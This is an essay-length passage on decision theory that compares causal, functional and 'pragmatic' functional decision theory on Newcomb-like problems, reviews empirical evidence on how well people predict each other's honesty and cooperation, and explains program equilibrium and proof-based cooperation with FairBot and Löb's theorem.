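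"Permits" is weaker than it may sound, as one of their examples shows. Dorothea and her twin Theodora have robbed a bank, and each must decide whether to testify against the other. Theodora decides twice, with a drug that erases her memory in between, and counts as cooperating only if she stays silent both times. Dorothea believes that if she stays silent with probability p, Theodora will do so on each occasion with probability

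F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Suppose Theodora runs three simulations of Dorothea on each of the two occasions, then copies the majority with probability 5/6 and does the opposite with probability 1/6. There are then six simulations and one real Dorothea, so Dorothea gives a probability of 6/7 to being simulated. CDT permits three policies in this case, meaning that if Dorothea expected to follow any one of them, she would have no reason to depart from it. She can stay silent about 88% of the time, about 36% of the time, or never. The first is the best of all possible policies, and the second is the worst.

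The approach fails when F jumps suddenly. Cooper and colleagues prove that in one such problem, CDT can't permit the single best policy if the agent's beliefs meet two mild conditions. She must allow that she could be any exact copy of herself that has a chance of existing, and give no probability to situations that can't arise. Nozick's rule against tossing a coin creates such a jump, because it applies however heavily the coin favours one-boxing. The positive results therefore don't cover his original predictor, although CDT might still permit one-boxing there.

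They also suggest that an agent might identify with a prediction that wasn't a simulation, because it behaves exactly as she does. That may be reasonable if somebody has modelled her thinking in detail, but it is hard to make sense of when the prediction comes from a blood test. The mathematics doesn't rule it out, because it takes F as given and leaves open why the forecast depends on the policy. An agent who put the geneticist's statistics into F would also take one box when the geneticist was the predictor. Somebody has to decide beforehand which correlations F should include, and EDT and FDT disagree about that.

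### Scots, lesions and foreign calculators

MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that FDT has no good answer to this question. Besides the example of the Scots and the English, he describes a predictor that knows how the agent acted on earlier occasions, and one that paints box A green because green is her favourite colour and she will struggle to leave it behind. None of these predictors runs anything like the agent's procedure, so FDT would recommend two-boxing in most versions of the problem that was supposed to motivate it. He thinks the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor used a simulation.

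Several commenters accept the verdict, since there is no point in giving up $1,000 when the predictor looks only at passports. This seems right, but it makes FDT harder to defend. Its defenders can no longer rely only on the fact that one-boxers end up rich, because the passport officer's one-boxers do too, averaging $750,000. They also have to show that one-boxers are rich because they one-box. Most of the passport officer's one-boxers are rich because they are Scottish, and each of them could have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes.

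If the Scots worked this out, they would all take both boxes and collect $1,001,000 each, and the passport officer would be wrong about every one of them. Her 75% record lasts only while people don't act on what they know about her. The simulator doesn't have this problem, because a change of mind shows up in the simulation. Faking a Scottish accent would help English players only if the predictor went by accents, which players can choose.

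Demski suggests that nationality may not be completely independent of the choice. Suppose 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and it explains how they and the agent decide about the boxes. If the agent's reasoning had led to a different choice, theirs might have too. But a shift of 10 percentage points would still leave at least 65% of Scots taking one box, so the passport officer would still fill the box for all of them.

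MacAskill's next objection is that there is no sharp line between a prediction and a statistical regularity. He imagines a physical condition, like the lesion, that inclines people to take one box and also causes money to appear in box B. Under FDT the agent takes both boxes. He then adds a person to the middle of this process, who notices the condition, realises that it will lead the agent to one-box, and puts the money in. MacAskill presumes that a follower of FDT will now want to one-box because somebody is making a prediction, although it seems arbitrary that this should matter. There could also be a series of intermediate cases in which the person understands less and less of what she is doing. At some point in the series FDT's recommendation must change, and he finds it very implausible that a tiny physical change could make so much difference.

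One commenter denies that the verdict changes when the person appears, because that person is reading a condition that the agent's decision doesn't affect, so the agent should still take both boxes. The commenter also replies to the series of cases by pointing out that choices often flip suddenly. If one hotel's price rises gradually, a traveller will eventually switch to its rival. But at that point the two hotels are equally attractive to him, so a small mistake makes almost no difference. By contrast, if a predictor either does or doesn't count as running the agent's procedure, with nothing in between, the value of one-boxing jumps by hundreds of thousands of dollars. FDT needs something that varies gradually, as the hotel's price does.

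The third objection concerns what it means to run the same procedure. MacAskill describes a foreign calculator that works like an ordinary one, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one would not. If the sign means "negative" abroad, the foreign calculator computes a sum and then negates the result, but if it means "positive", the two calculators do the same thing in different notation. MacAskill thinks there is no fact beyond these interpretations about which algorithm the machine is running. If he is right, the same is true of the simulator's copy, and FDT gives no definite advice even in its best case. Under a looser standard, a process would count as running the agent's algorithm if it matched under some interpretation. If some process in the US economy happened to match, she would have to imagine the economy changing with her choice of boxes.

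### A correspondence that the agent can use

Pragmatic FDT, a recent variant of the theory, doesn't try to say when two algorithms are really the same. It asks whether the agent can find a correspondence between her own decisions and some other process, check it and gain by it. She decides in four steps:

1. She works out what CDT recommends and how much she can expect from it.
2. She looks for processes elsewhere in the world that probably correspond to her own decision process.
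3. For each one, she finds the policy that would be best if adopting it also fixed what the other process does. She weights the result by the probability that the correspondence is real, and assumes that otherwise the world takes no notice of her policy.
4. If the best of these policies beats the CDT figure, she adopts it. If none does, she does what CDT recommends.

Two processes correspond if one is a relabelling of the other. Let f be the function from the agent's inputs to her outputs, g the function that the other process computes, and φ a dictionary that pairs each input or output of f with one of g. The processes correspond if g(φ(x)) = φ(f(x)) for every input x that matters. The two calculators correspond under a dictionary that adds or removes the minus sign. A simulation that output its choice in French would also correspond to the agent, since the predictor would fill the box in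 response to "une boîte" just as it would for "one box".

This answers most of the calculator objection. The agent only needs to know which of the simulation's outputs leads the predictor to put money in the box, which is an ordinary fact about the predictor. She doesn't need to know what a symbol in the simulation means. This also answers the objection about the economy, at least in practice. With enough ingenuity, people can pair almost any process with their own decisions after the event, but nobody has found a pairing with the US economy that an agent could use to get something she wanted.

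Checking a correspondence can be easy or very hard. An exact copy or the same code on another machine needs little checking, apart from problems such as hardware faults. Two differently written programs may give the same answers, as two sorting methods do. Two negotiators from one culture may match only in how they respond to a low offer. An agent who can't see inside a process can try many inputs and look for one where its output differs from hers. If somebody claims to be a predictor, she can ask for a randomised trial to make sure that the person's track record doesn't come from a gene.

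An agent can exploit a correspondence if acting on it yields more than the CDT figure and the agent can carry out the policy it calls for. Parfit's hitchhiker would do best by looking trustworthy and then keeping the money, but he can't fake trustworthiness. He may, however, be able to dwell on his gratitude until he really is willing to pay.

On this account, MacAskill is right that the verdict flips, and it should. The agent takes both boxes from the passport officer and the geneticist, because no available method could show that her nationality or her genes correspond to her decision. She takes one box from a good simulator. If she becomes clever enough to tell when she is in the simulation, the verdict flips back to taking both boxes in reality, though she still takes one in the simulation. A predictor who pays only for the theory's second-best choice would defeat it, as the evil problems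 defeat other theories. The theory also does without an account of impossible hypotheticals like FDT's, so an agent who can't find a correspondence acts as though there were none.

### How much tracking is enough

The probability in the third step supplies the gradual quantity that FDT needed. Let q be the probability that the forecast tracks the agent's choice, so that a different choice would have come with a different forecast. Otherwise the forecast is fixed whatever she does, and box B is full with some probability c. The expected values are

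- one-boxing: q × 1,000,000 + (1 − q) × c × 1,000,000
- two-boxing: (1 − q) × c × 1,000,000 + 1,000

The terms with c cancel out. One-boxing is better by q × 1,000,000 − 1,000, which is positive when q exceeds 1,000 / 1,000,000, or 0.001. As q passes this point, the advantage rises smoothly through zero, like the difference between the two hotels. An agent who is slightly wrong about q near the cutoff loses only a few dollars.

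(Read literally, the fourth step compares one-boxing with CDT's own estimate for two-boxing, c × 1,000,000 + 1,000, which leaves out the tracking. That would raise the cutoff to 0.001/(1 − c), or 0.002 when c is one half. It seems better to value both choices in the same way.)

The predictor's accuracy is a different number. If b is the share of fixed forecasts that turn out to be right, then

accuracy = q + (1 − q) × b

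The passport officer and the geneticist have a b of 0.75 and a q of zero. The predictor who tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate has a b of 0.5 and a q of 0.5. All three are right 75% of the time. A gene that predicted choices with 99.9% accuracy would give the agent no reason to leave $1,000 behind. But if a predictor read the agent's choice once in 100 cases and otherwise guessed at random, one-boxing would be worth $9,000 more than two-boxing, even though the predictor would be right only 50.5% of the time. When the fixed forecasts are random guesses, a q of 0.001 corresponds to an accuracy of 50.05%, which is EDT's cutoff in the ordinary problem. The two theories disagree to the extent that the predictor's accuracy comes from traits.

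The commitment test could be turned into an experiment to estimate q. Before the forecast, the experimenter would bind a random half of the players to take one box and the rest to take both, then measure how much more often the predictor fills box B for the first group. The passport officer would fill it equally often for both groups, while the coin-tossing simulator would fill it about 50 percentage points more often for the first.

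The judge of character falls in between. If she would be right 70% of the time from a player's age and occupation alone, and the interview raises this to 75% because she sometimes sees what the player will do, then q is 0.05/0.30, or one sixth, and one-boxing is worth about $166,000 more. The inventor of pragmatic FDT holds that an agent should usually take both boxes from a shrewd human predictor, because gut instinct is limited and it is hard to convey "I will take one box if you can tell that I will". At Newcomb's stakes, this doesn't follow from the theory's own steps, because taking both boxes would be right only if the judge's impression tracked the choice in fewer than one in 1,000 cases.

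It is much easier to defend when the prizes are closer together. The last column below gives the accuracy at each cutoff, assuming the predictor guesses at random whenever her forecast doesn't track the choice.

| Box A | Box B, if full | q needed for one-boxing | Accuracy, with random guesses otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.001 | 50.05% |
| $1,000 | $10,000 | 0.1 | 55% |
| $1,000 | $2,000 | 0.5 | 75% |
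| $1,000 | $1,250 | 0.8 | 90% |

With $10,000 in box B, the judge's q of one sixth is still enough to justify taking only that box. With $2,000 it falls well short, and the agent should take both boxes even though the judge is right about three people in four. An employer deciding whether to trust someone with the till usually faces stakes closer to these than to Newcomb's. Whether the applicant gains by being honest then depends on how much of her judgement comes from his future conduct and how much from his accent.

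## How well people can be read

An employer deciding whether to trust an applicant with the till cannot see his policy, so she has to infer it from his record, his reputation, what he says about stealing, and his face and voice. His record shows what he did, but only in situations that have come up, so an honest applicant just out of school will look less reliable than an equally honest one with ten years in shops. His reputation is other people's summary of his record, mixed with gossip. He may be sincere when he says stealing is wrong, but a thief can say the same thing just as easily. His face and voice show at most what he feels or believes at the time.

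### Transparent and translucent agents

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier asked whether people benefit from being trustworthy when others can read them only imperfectly. His test case was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose they get $2 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $3 and the other gets nothing. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

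Gauthier compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always defects here. A constrained maximiser cooperates with anyone she expects to cooperate, and otherwise defects. If people are transparent, so that everyone can see everyone else's disposition, constrained maximisers get $2 from each other and straightforward maximisers never get more than $1. If people are opaque, nobody can tell the two apart and the straightforward maximisers do better. Gauthier thought real people are translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than chance but not with certainty.

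His condition for when the cooperative disposition pays uses three numbers. Let m be the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate, e the chance that a constrained maximiser is taken in by a straightforward one, and s the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Everyone gets $1 unless one of these things happens, so the expected payoffs are

- constrained maximiser: 1 + s × m − (1 − s) × e
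- straightforward maximiser: 1 + 2 × s × e

A constrained maximiser expects more than a straightforward one when m/e exceeds 2 + (1 − s)/s. If half the population are constrained maximisers, they must recognise each other more than three times as often as they are fooled. If only a tenth are, the ratio must be above 11. When the share is half, m is 0.6 and e is 0.15, a constrained maximiser expects about $1.23 and a straightforward one $1.15. If e rises to 0.25, the straightforward maximiser expects more, at about $1.25 against $1.18.

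Gauthier did not explain what makes a disposition visible. The economist Robert Frank offered an explanation in *Passions within Reason* (1988), which treats emotions as commitments that other people can see. In one example, a man owns a $200 briefcase, and going to court over its theft would cost him $300 in lost earnings. A thief who thinks he is rational will steal it. If he would plainly be angry enough to go to court anyway, the thief leaves the briefcase alone, and the owner never has to go. Similarly, someone who would plainly feel too guilty to cheat attracts partners. Both feelings have these effects because people find them hard to fake.

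That explanation also makes human prediction less like that of a predictor that knows only what an agent would do. If a blush is credible because nobody can deliberately produce or suppress it, then a passenger who would pay purely because he follows FDT may show none of the expected feeling. An observer who looks for guilt would then turn him away and accept a more emotional passenger, even though both would pay.

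Natural selection need not have made people good at reading each other. Frank argued that it favours more scrutiny as encounters with cheats become more harmful. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* argues that it also favours more skill at manipulation as the gains from cheating rise. The two abilities could stay evenly matched indefinitely, or one could become stronger.

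### When a decision leaks

Game theorists usually assume that if one player changes her strategy, the others keep theirs. Halpern and Pass drop this assumption in *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (2013). In their opening example, two firms each decide whether to sue the other. Suing brings a reward r and being sued costs a much larger amount p, so suing is better whatever the other firm does. But each firm must discuss its plans with its board, and the plans leak with probability ε. A firm that expects its rival to respond to a leak by suing will hold back if p × ε is greater than r. With a reward of $1 million and a penalty of $50 million, suing and holding back are equally good when the chance of a leak is 1 in 50.

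Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, apply the idea to people in laboratory experiments. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating costs a player c and gives her partner b. A player who intends to cooperate thinks that her partner will do so with probability β. If she switches to defecting, she thinks that her partner will notice with probability α and defect as well. Her expected payoffs are

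- cooperating: β × b − c
- switching to defection: (1 − α) × β × b

Cooperation is better when α × β × b > c. If b is $10, c is $2 and β is 0.6, she needs to think her partner would notice more than a third of the time. When β is 1, the condition is the same as the one for taking a single box from a predictor who sometimes tracks the choice, with α as the probability of tracking, b as the $1 million and c as the $1,000.

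The timing is different, however. The firm's plan leaks before its rival acts, so deciding to sue causes the rival to sue, and a follower of CDT can take that into account. Parfit's driver, like Newcomb's predictor, has to judge before the decision is made, so she can pick up only on what is already true of the passenger.

In an experiment by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, which Capraro and Halpern discuss, 63% of players defected when they did not know what their partners had chosen, and about 90% defected when they did know. A player who knows her partner's choice can no longer affect it by leaking her intentions, so she is in much the same position as a rescued hitchhiker deciding whether to pay the driver.

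Capraro and Halpern suggest that people learn in daily life that others can partly read them, and still believe it in the laboratory, even though the players there are usually anonymous and connected by computer. They do not claim that anybody in these experiments could actually be read. There is some evidence that people overrate how readable they are, since liars overestimate how easily others can detect their lies. So the model could explain why people cooperate even if α is actually close to zero. Capraro and Halpern also accept that other motives probably contribute.

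### Catching liars

The largest body of evidence on how well people can be read is about detecting lies. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 documents covering 24,483 judges. In a typical experiment, strangers with no special training or equipment judge whether people are lying or telling the truth. Judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly classified 61% of true statements and 47% of lies.

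Seeing the speaker's face barely helped participants detect lies. Those who saw a video without sound were right 50.5% of the time, compared with 53% for sound alone and 54% for both. Participants who read transcripts did about as well as those who only heard the sound, which suggests that most of the useful information was in the words. People whose jobs involve spotting lies, such as police officers and judges, did no better than others when they assessed the same statements. Talent for spotting lies also seems to be rare. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, a later analysis by Bond and DePaulo found that the best individual scores, around 75%, were no higher than luck would produce among so many participants.

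*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) compared two explanations for this poor performance. Judges might look for the wrong signs, or liars might show too few signs to detect. Four meta-analyses supported the second explanation. The signs judges associate with lying, such as seeming ambivalent, largely match the signs liars show, but those signs are weak, so training people to look for different ones would not help much.

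Parfit's passenger would be at a particular disadvantage, because a dying man's desperation for a lift may make him look dishonest. Across the studies, judges watching silent video believed 54% of speakers who had no particular reason to want to be believed and 47% of those who had one.

Judges believed 61% of true statements and about 52% of lies, and this gap of nine percentage points matters more here than their overall accuracy. Suppose that the driver judges the passenger's promise equally well, and that the passenger either means it and pays or is lying. At the original stakes, an honest passenger expects to lose $390,610 and a liar $480,000, so it is still much better to be honest. But if his life were not at stake and the lift were worth $5,000 to him, being believed nine points more often would gain him an average of $450, and paying $1,000 in 61% of cases would cost him an average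 of $610. Under these assumptions, it is better to be honest only if the lift is worth more than about $6,800.

Overall accuracy also depends on how many people lie. Most experiments use equal numbers of lies and truths, and *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines the consequences of this convention. Because judges tend to believe people, they would be correct about 60% of the time if almost everybody told the truth, even though they would be no better at distinguishing lies from truths.

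Judges in these experiments detect an internal state, which is that the speaker believes something other than what she says. The experimenters usually decide who lies, so the results show that judges respond at least partly to the lie itself and not just to the sort of person who tells lies. But most of the statements are not promises, and the studies do not track what the speakers do later, so they cannot show whether a judge could pick out someone who sincerely promises to pay and then doesn't.

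### Forecasting cooperation

In 1993, Frank and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested directly how well people predict each other's conduct. Groups of three strangers talked for half an hour, knowing that they would then play a Prisoner's Dilemma with each other. They could make promises, but nobody could enforce them. Each player then chose in private and predicted what the other two would do.

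Players cooperated about 74% of the time. Their predictions of cooperation were right in 81% of cases and their predictions of defection in 57%, more than twice the rate of defection. These rates imply that they were right about 76% of the time overall, which is much better than guessing at random but only slightly better than the 74% they would have scored by always predicting cooperation. They predicted cooperation from about 89% of the people who cooperated and 60% of those who defected.

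Other studies have replicated the finding. In *We can see inside*, Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) ran three more studies, pooled them with all known replications, and found that people forecast each other's choices better than chance. They stress that the players had a reason to deceive, unlike in much other research on first impressions. In another replication, the economist Jeannette Brosig got the same result after excluding predictions about players who had openly said they would defect.

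Players could make these forecasts by noticing the group's mood, without reading anyone's policy, because a friendly conversation can make a whole group more cooperative. Each player also made her choices in only one setting, so the experiment doesn't show what she would have done in another, such as if she had learned her partner's choice first. It can't distinguish a partner who sensed a settled disposition from one who noticed a passing mood.

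Nor were the players reliable enough to satisfy Gauthier's condition at the payoffs used above. If cooperators recognise each other 79% of the time (0.89 × 0.89) and defectors fool them 60% of the time, the ratio m/e is about 1.3, and it has to exceed 2 even when nearly everybody is trustworthy. Cooperation needs to be more productive. If mutual cooperation paid $9 each and cheating a cooperator paid $10, the required ratio would be 1.25 in an evenly divided population, and the cooperative disposition would pay. (This treats everyone who cooperated as a constrained maximiser, although some of them may cooperate with anybody.)

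Television games offer higher stakes. In a split-or-steal game, the last two contestants each choose whether to share the jackpot or steal it. If only one steals, that contestant gets everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. The economists Michèle Belot, V. Bhaskar and Jeroen van de Ven, in *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?* (2012), showed people recordings of one such programme and asked how likely each contestant was to share. Their estimates were on average seven percentage points higher for contestants who shared than for those who didn't. Observers correctly expected women, and contestants who volunteered a promise, to share more often.

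A contestant's decision can't change her sex, so the contribution of sex to the seven points gives her no reason to share. Her decision can't change what she has studied either. Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993), in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, investigated whether exposure to economists' model of self-interest makes people behave more selfishly. If it does, an economics degree is evidence about a player's policy and may have helped to form it, but she will have the degree whatever she chooses. A volunteered promise is more informative, because a contestant who means to share may be more willing to make one. We can't tell from the recordings alone how many promises would have been different if the contestant had been going to choose differently.

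The following table uses the gap in each study to estimate how often the forecast tracks the choice. This estimate may be too high, because part of the gap may come from traits and moods. The last column shows the minimum ratio of the reward for being trusted to what the agent gives up by being trustworthy, under the simple rule for Newcomb's boxes.

| Evidence | Trusted, among the trustworthy | Trusted, among the others | Gap | Reward needed, as a multiple of the cost |
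|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging statements by strangers | 61% | 52% | 9 points | 11 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma after half an hour's talk | 89% | 60% | 29 points | 3.4 |
| Television game | not comparable | not comparable | 7 points | 14 |

Brain scanners might seem closer to Nozick's predictor. Chun Siong Soon and colleagues (2008) asked people in a scanner to press a left or right button whenever they liked. The researchers could use brain activity to predict which button a person would press with about 60% accuracy, several seconds before the person reported having decided. Thomas Baumgartner and colleagues (2009) studied a choice with more at stake, in which players in a trust game promised to return money and were later free to keep it. Brain activity at the time of the promise helped predict who would break it.

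Both studies measured an internal state that comes before the choice. For the button presses, this may be only a slight leaning towards one side. People who try to act randomly also tend to fall into patterns, so somebody with a list of the earlier presses might predict well without a scanner. The activity that preceded broken promises could reflect a plan to cheat, in which case it would indicate the player's policy. It could also reflect unease in people who were undecided and later gave in to temptation, and it would then indicate a feeling that often goes with that policy. To tell these apart, researchers would have to test whether the activity changes when the same person has a reason to keep her promise. The same question applies to eye movements, which can be recorded with cheaper equipment. According to Skoltech's *Eyes Wide Open* (2017), they can also indicate whether a player is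 about to cooperate or betray.

### What does the driver read?

None of these studies settles a dispute about Parfit's hitchhiker that resurfaced in 2026. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026), a defence of FDT, concedes that a passing driver cannot inspect a passenger's source code. But it argues that people constantly reveal the rules they follow, some by publishing long blog posts saying they wouldn't pay. The problem is common, since an employer who hires only people she expects to work hard is in the driver's position. An agent who can commit herself in advance has an advantage in such cases.

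Some commenters reply that under FDT a passenger would not pay a human driver, because the driver runs no version of his reasoning. She looks at his facial expressions, which correlate with his later decision in ways he can't control. One commenter says she reads his belief about what he will do. In that case, the ideal passenger would believe that he was going to pay and then not pay. He would even pay $50 to have the false belief implanted temporarily, if it saved him the $100 fare.

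The commenters are surely right that the driver reads the passenger's beliefs about what he will do. If his bank had secretly arranged to pay her on his arrival, whatever he decided, his face could not reveal the arrangement, because he wouldn't know about it. But his face may still depend on his reasoning. If he forms his belief by thinking through the moment at the cash machine, he has already run the relevant part of his own decision procedure. The driver then reads the result off his face, much as somebody can read a calculator's display without doing the sum. The commenter who raised the point about beliefs allows for this in a later edit, but notes that the passenger would then be the one making the prediction.

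How often this happens is an empirical question. A vain passenger believes he will pay because he thinks of himself as a man of honour, and he would believe it however he was going to reason in the city. Another passenger expects to pay for good reasons, but on arrival someone gives him an argument he had never considered for keeping the money, and his earlier expression could not have reflected his response to it. In both cases the driver's accuracy comes from something other than the decision.

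Soares suggests in *Notes on can you control the past* that a predictor can succeed by copying only a small part of a person. He distinguishes the whole person from the simple procedure she uses on a simple problem. A weak predictor called Omicron might fail to predict what picture someone would draw but easily predict that she would take one box. A driver could likewise reason "he keeps his promises, and this is a promise" and reach the same conclusion as the passenger by the same steps. This is plausible if the passenger really follows such a rule. If he weighs each case afresh, the driver's short argument is only a guess about how he usually decides.

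At the original stakes, which account is right usually matters little because, as with Newcomb's boxes, paying is worthwhile even if the forecast only occasionally tracks the passenger's reasoning. The commenters' objection is decisive only if FDT requires the driver to run the same algorithm as the passenger, or if the amounts at stake are close.

### Newcomb-like problems in ordinary life

In an earlier post, *Newcomblike problems are the norm*, Soares makes the general claim that most human decisions involving other people are Newcomb-like. He argues that this is because people form impressions of each other at first sight, read expressions that nobody fully controls, and usually get to know someone before hiring them, sharing a flat with them or making a deal with them. When he worked at Google and needed several team leaders to approve a project, he pitched it differently to each, based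 on how he expected them to decide.

His worked example is a job interview. A candidate will behave either boldly or timidly, and if she knows which, her demeanour shows it beforehand. A candidate who looks confident on arrival gets the job, worth $100,000, however she then behaves. One who looks shy gets nothing if she is timid, and if she is bold the interviewer laughs at her, which is as bad as losing $10. In the interview, a follower of CDT reasons that her demeanour has already made its impression, so timidity can't hurt and may save her $10. Because she knows she will reason this way, she arrives looking shy. Boldness would be the better policy even if demeanour matched later behaviour only slightly more often than chance.

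Soares's evidence may be too general, because information also leaks in the smoking lesion problem. His definition excludes that problem by requiring that somebody who was going to act differently would have leaked different information, but the fact that first impressions are better than chance doesn't show that they meet this condition. The brief facial expressions he mentions are also infrequent and a poor guide to deception.

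Another reply is that people can be judged by their reputation. Soares describes two acquaintances who are unreliable, can't hold down a job and blame bad luck. He thinks they give themselves away and would gain by becoming trustworthy. They would gain, but an employer can tell they are unreliable from their repeated lateness, without reading their faces. Each late arrival helps cause their next disappointment, and CDT can take this into account without any change.

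Suppose that a trader gains $1,000 today by cheating a customer but loses $200 in every later dealing with him. If each dealing has a probability w of being followed by another, her expected loss is $200 × w/(1 − w), which exceeds $1,000 when w is above five sixths. Gossip adds to the loss, because customers who have never met her can hear that she cheated. In both cases people respond to what she has already done, so her reason to be honest is purely causal.

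Soares accepts that honour and concern for reputation probably developed in small groups where people met repeatedly, but notes that they also help people in one-off dealings. That is true, and it makes the behaviour hard to interpret. A traveller who tips a waiter she will never see again may be following a policy that makes sense in a world of predictors, a habit that usually benefits her for ordinary reasons, or a wish to be kind. Capraro and Halpern cite experiments in which people cooperated more when they had to decide quickly, which fits the idea that cooperation is a habit. Voting is similarly ambiguous. Some people offer it as an example of FDT in action because a voter's reasoning resembles that of many others, but a commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* answers that people vote because they value doing so and like to be seen doing it.

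The philosopher R. A. Briggs takes the opposite view from Soares, arguing in *Real-Life Newcomb Problems?* that cases in which the decision rules really disagree are rare, and that changing some other part of the problem's description can often deal with them. This probably works for the interview. If the candidate can practise the night before, CDT recommends that earlier choice because practising will cause her to look confident. The rules still disagree if she has no chance to prepare, or if at the decisive moment she can still abandon what she practised and gain by doing so.

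The two views are partly compatible, because Soares counts every situation in which others act on what they know of a person's decisions, including many where, he says, CDT does no worse. Briggs counts only cases where CDT and its rivals recommend different choices. In those cases, the other person has to act first, on evidence that would have been different if the later choice were going to be different. There must also be too little future contact for reputation to determine the choice. A lift in the desert meets these conditions better than most jobs, friendships or business deals.

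Even knowing someone for years may not reveal their policy, because different policies can produce the same behavior. Suppose two colleagues have helped each other every week for ten years. One would stop at the first refusal and the other would carry on regardless, but their records are identical as long as neither refuses. Rossetti and Hilbe (2024) find a related limit in research on reciprocity, where theoretical models describe well the situations in which people cooperate but are less successful at predicting which strategies people use in games with no fixed end.

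## How well computer programs can be read

The difference between the two colleagues stays hidden because neither of them ever refuses. If they were programs, someone could give a copy of each a refusal as input and see what it did next. A predictor who knows only what an agent would do is therefore easiest to imagine when the agent is a program, which is the case Dai, Yudkowsky and Soares had in mind.

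A predictor can work out what a program will do by running it, by proving something about its output, or by inspecting its text. Suppose one program consists of the instruction "cooperate", while another adds 2 and 2 and cooperates if the result is 4. Both cooperate when run, and this is easy to prove. But a predictor that looks for the one-line text will accept the first and reject the second. Predictors that run programs or prove things about them can respond to behaviour alone, although they could also respond to running time. Predictors that inspect the text usually respond to how the program is written as well as to what it does.

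### Programs that compare texts

These methods lead to different results in games where each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's text and returns an action. We use the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as before. Each player gets $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $3 and the other player gets nothing.

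In the 1980s, J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each described a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Moshe Tennenholtz reproduced the result in 2004 and called a pair of such programs a program equilibrium, meaning neither player can gain by submitting a different program. If both players submit this program, each gets $2. If one switches to a different program, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most $1. In the ordinary game, mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium.

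Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this program CliqueBot and point out that its cooperation is fragile. If two people write it slightly differently, the two versions defect against each other. A list of approved texts would help only with the variations someone had thought of.

CliqueBot also fails the swap test. Suppose somebody writes a program that compares its opponent's text with CliqueBot's text instead of its own. This program acts as CliqueBot would against every opponent, so the two have the same policy. When they meet, the new program cooperates, but CliqueBot defects because their texts differ, and the new program gets nothing. An exact copy of CliqueBot would have received $2 in the same match.

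### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues study a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. If PA proves only true statements, FairBot is "unexploitable", meaning that it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. CliqueBot is unexploitable too, but FairBot's cooperation is also "robust", meaning that it doesn't depend on the two programs having the same text.

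When two FairBots meet, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so it would be consistent with their instructions for both to cooperate or for both to defect. Slepnev proved that they cooperate, using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Under Löb's theorem, PA can prove a statement X whenever it can prove "if PA proves X, then X is true".

This is surprising because the condition looks easy to meet. Everything PA proves is true, but PA can't prove this about its own proofs in general. To see why the theorem holds, suppose that PA meets the condition for X, and add "X is false" to PA as an axiom. The enlarged system can prove that PA doesn't prove X. It can also prove that if PA doesn't prove X, adding "X is false" creates no contradiction. It therefore proves its own consistency, which by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem only an inconsistent system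 can do. So the added axiom contradicts PA, which means that PA proves X.

For two FairBots, let X be the statement "both programs cooperate". The argument then has three steps:

1. Suppose PA proves X. Then it proves that the second program cooperates, so the first program's search succeeds and the first program cooperates. The second cooperates for the same reason, so X is true.
2. The first step relies only on what the programs' instructions are, so PA can carry it out. PA therefore proves "if PA proves X, then X is true".
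3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X. Both searches succeed, and both programs cooperate.

The argument doesn't depend on the programs being alike, so it also works for FairBots written in different programming languages, and even for some that use different axioms.

FairBot is what Barasz and colleagues call a modal agent, a program that acts on what is provable about its opponent's actions. They show that modal agents respond only to behaviour, in the sense that a modal agent treats two opponents alike if PA can prove that they act alike against every program. As with provably extensional problems, it matters that PA can prove this, so FairBot defects against a program that cooperates if and only if PA is consistent.

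FairBot gives up $1 whenever it meets a program that always cooperates, because it could have defected without being punished. PrudentBot, a more demanding modal agent, also looks for a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It uses stronger axioms for this, because proving that FairBot would defect means proving that a search will fail. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against unconditional cooperators. It is a counterfactual predictor because it acts on what its opponent would do in a match that isn't taking place. Barasz and colleagues prove that a modal agent can't distinguish FairBot from an unconditional cooperator in this way if it considers only the current match. Both opponents provably cooperate in that match, so an agent that provably cooperates with FairBot must also cooperate with the unconditional cooperator.

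A program that responds only to behaviour can still reward strange behaviour. TrollBot cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with an unconditional defector, much like the mind reader who pays people for two-boxing in someone else's Newcomb's problem. Barasz and colleagues don't expect a program like TrollBot to arise naturally. They also acknowledge that their setting is artificial, because the programs exchange source code with perfect reliability and may need impossibly long computations. They see only a very slight resemblance between this setting and how people read each other.

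### Proofs of limited length

An actual program has to limit its search for proofs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for systems with limited memory and speed, so cooperation by proof doesn't require unlimited resources. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is a FairBot that considers only proofs of up to k symbols. Two DupocBots cooperate when k is large enough, although one might expect them to need an endless series of proofs about each other's proofs, which would exceed any limit.

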